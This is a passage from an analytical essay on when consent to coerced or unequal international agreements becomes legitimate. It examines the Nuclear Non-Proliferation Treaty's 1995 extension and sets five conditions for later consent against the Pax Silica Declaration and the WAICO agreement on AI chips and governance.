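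The old coercion still shaped the new bargain. After 130 years several million Russians lived on the land, and no Chinese negotiator could sensibly have asked for it back. A fresh agreement can be free and still start from conditions that force created. I think we have to accept this, because otherwise no forced settlement could ever become legitimate. But it gives a strong state a reason to entrench its gains early. If a country's ministries spend ten years building their systems around one supplier's chips under a coerced agreement, even a free renegotiation will start from that dependence.

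### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent for a security arrangement with unequal duties is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their nuclear weapons, and commits every other member to have none. In exchange, the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

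Some states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under well-documented pressure. South Korea ratified in April 1975 after Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor and the United States also pressed it to join. Ukraine, which had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, joined in 1994 after Washington and Moscow both pressed it during an economic collapse. It received reactor fuel, money to dismantle missiles, and security assurances that Russia broke in 2014. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons traces how American officials used persuasion, inducements and sometimes threats to expand membership, and finds that states closely tied to the American-led order generally joined more readily. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman go further in "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), treating the treaty as a bargain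 between the superpowers to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats objected that the treaty restrained states without nuclear weapons much more than states with them, and offered no adequate protection against China, which had tested a bomb in 1964. Indira Gandhi warned parliament in April 1968 that India might lose foreign aid over the decision. The consequences were serious but bearable. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries tightened their rules, and for decades India could buy little nuclear fuel or technology abroad. In 2008 the suppliers gave India an exemption without requiring it to join the treaty.

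India's experience shows that a very large country with its own scientists could refuse. It is much weaker evidence that South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence, could have done the same.

Because Italy and West Germany, among others, resisted a permanent commitment, the treaty's drafters provided that after 25 years a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. It satisfies Simmons's first three conditions almost perfectly, since every member knew the question, the date and how to object.

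It is less clear whether states could object safely. American diplomats had spent well over a year visiting capitals to win support for indefinite extension. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, had favoured a limited extension and resigned when his government changed its position. Indonesia and about ten other states proposed rolling periods of 25 years. The delegates also argued at length over the voting method. Many non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, presumably to protect themselves from reprisals, while Western governments wanted an open one.

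Canada had collected more than a hundred co-sponsors for indefinite extension, and the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, had the conference adopt, without a vote, a decision that a majority supported it. The decision was part of a package with stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. Several Arab states and Malaysia then put their objections on record.

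I think most non-nuclear states agreed freely. Canada, Australia and many others wanted permanence for their own safety, because the treaty restrains their neighbours as well as themselves. The consent of some other states was doubtful, and a secret ballot would have shown how many. The decision also ended the members' only chance to let the treaty lapse. Review conferences have continued, but a state disappointed with the pace of disarmament can now only complain or leave. Only North Korea has tried to leave, announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

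### Five conditions for later consent

Later consent can count only after the original threat has ended. Ukraine's parliament ratified the minerals agreement within about a week of its signing, while the country still needed American weapons, and a vote taken under the same pressure does very little to repair the original consent. Once the threat has ended, the arguments and the history suggest five conditions that later consent should meet.

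The most important of these is an exit that the state can realistically take, for the reason Hume gave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, a model clause close to the one in the draft superintelligence agreement, makes leaving much harder, since the departing state must give up the ability to build dangerous AI. Safety may justify that rule, but under it a member's decision to stay would be weak evidence of consent.

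Members also need a periodic review at which they decide whether to continue, because otherwise nobody asks them. Reviews should be frequent enough for an unhappy state to plan around. For an arrangement that supplies chips, it would make sense to hold the review shortly before members have to replace their hardware, when changing suppliers costs least.

A state that accepted one set of rules has not accepted whatever rules other states replace them with, so it needs a say in any amendments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the five nuclear powers a veto over amendments, but a small state can tolerate that veto because an amendment binds only the members that ratify it.

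A state's freedom to join rival arrangements matters because having alternatives makes it feasible to leave. An arrangement may restrict this freedom if it has a good reason, such as keeping shared chip designs from a competitor.

Unlike a declaration, domestic ratification involves a delay and a chance of refusal. It matters most where the legislature is actually able to refuse.

Few treaties would pass all five tests. The UN Charter, for example, has no exit clause and lets any one of five states block an amendment. But the tests apply only to members with a credible complaint about how they came to sign, because a state that joined freely has no defect in its consent to repair.

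### Pax Silica and WAICO against the conditions

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. News reports on the signing ceremony left out most of its terms. The Pax Silica Declaration is short enough that NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints it in full.

| Condition | Pax Silica Declaration | WAICO agreement |
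|---|---|---|
| Affordable exit | Free at any time in law; nothing on what a leaver would lose | At least one year's notice; unpaid dues remain owing |
| Periodic review | None | Annual Council sessions, but no known vote on renewal |
| Share in the rules | No procedure | Consensus, then two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Freedom to join rivals | The text allows it; the August 2026 draft letter would not have | Open to all states; no known exclusivity rule |
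| Domestic ratification | Not required | Required of signatories; three ratifications bring it into force |

Pax Silica's signatories are legally freer than WAICO's members will be, but the Declaration gives them no occasion to renew or refuse their consent. If a state signed in June 2026 and says nothing until 2036, its silence will be very weak evidence that it still consents. Ten of the signatories, but not the others, took a new step in November by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which is good evidence that those ten still wanted to belong.

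Over time, states will probably have more to lose by leaving Pax Silica. NE Global expected the group's early work to include coordinated policies on export controls and investment screening. If members license chips to one another on easier terms, a state that leaves will lose those terms. That would be fair, but Simmons's fifth condition would not be met if Washington then treated the state worse than a country that had never signed.

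On paper, WAICO is easier to leave. Its agreement has a withdrawal clause, so members need not rely on the Vienna Convention's default rule for treaties without one. Dues will follow a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the Council can take a country's level of development into account, so unpaid dues are unlikely to keep a poor member from leaving.

Members' conduct is more informative about rivals than the text is. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, lists 37 members. They include Malaysia and Cambodia, which had both signed trade agreements with the United States nine months earlier, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to Pax Silica.

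The voting rule deserves more suspicion. The organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). If all 38 ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and if everyone present voted, 18 members, fewer than half the total, could carry a decision over the others' objections. Magliveras worries more about the opening months, when the organisation could start work with three members and two would be a quorum. Those first members could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and states that ratified later would join on terms they had no part in writing.

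The Council's decision-making powers also matter. One of WAICO's functions is to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and Magliveras thinks it could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. If so, a member could acquire duties that its parliament never saw. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be truly pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. If a ministry has built its systems to those standards, a year's notice of withdrawal would leave it little time to change them.

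The states that signed in Shanghai are in an unusually good position to cure any defect in their signatures, because most of them have not yet ratified and so are not yet bound. China's legislature ratified on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify. Any other signatory that felt pushed in July can still publish the text, let its parliament debate it, and refuse. If it ratifies after a debate in which refusal was a real possibility, it will find it hard to argue later that it never agreed. A government that does not dare refuse could follow Chiang's example and deposit a written statement with its ratification, naming the points on which its silence does not mean consent.
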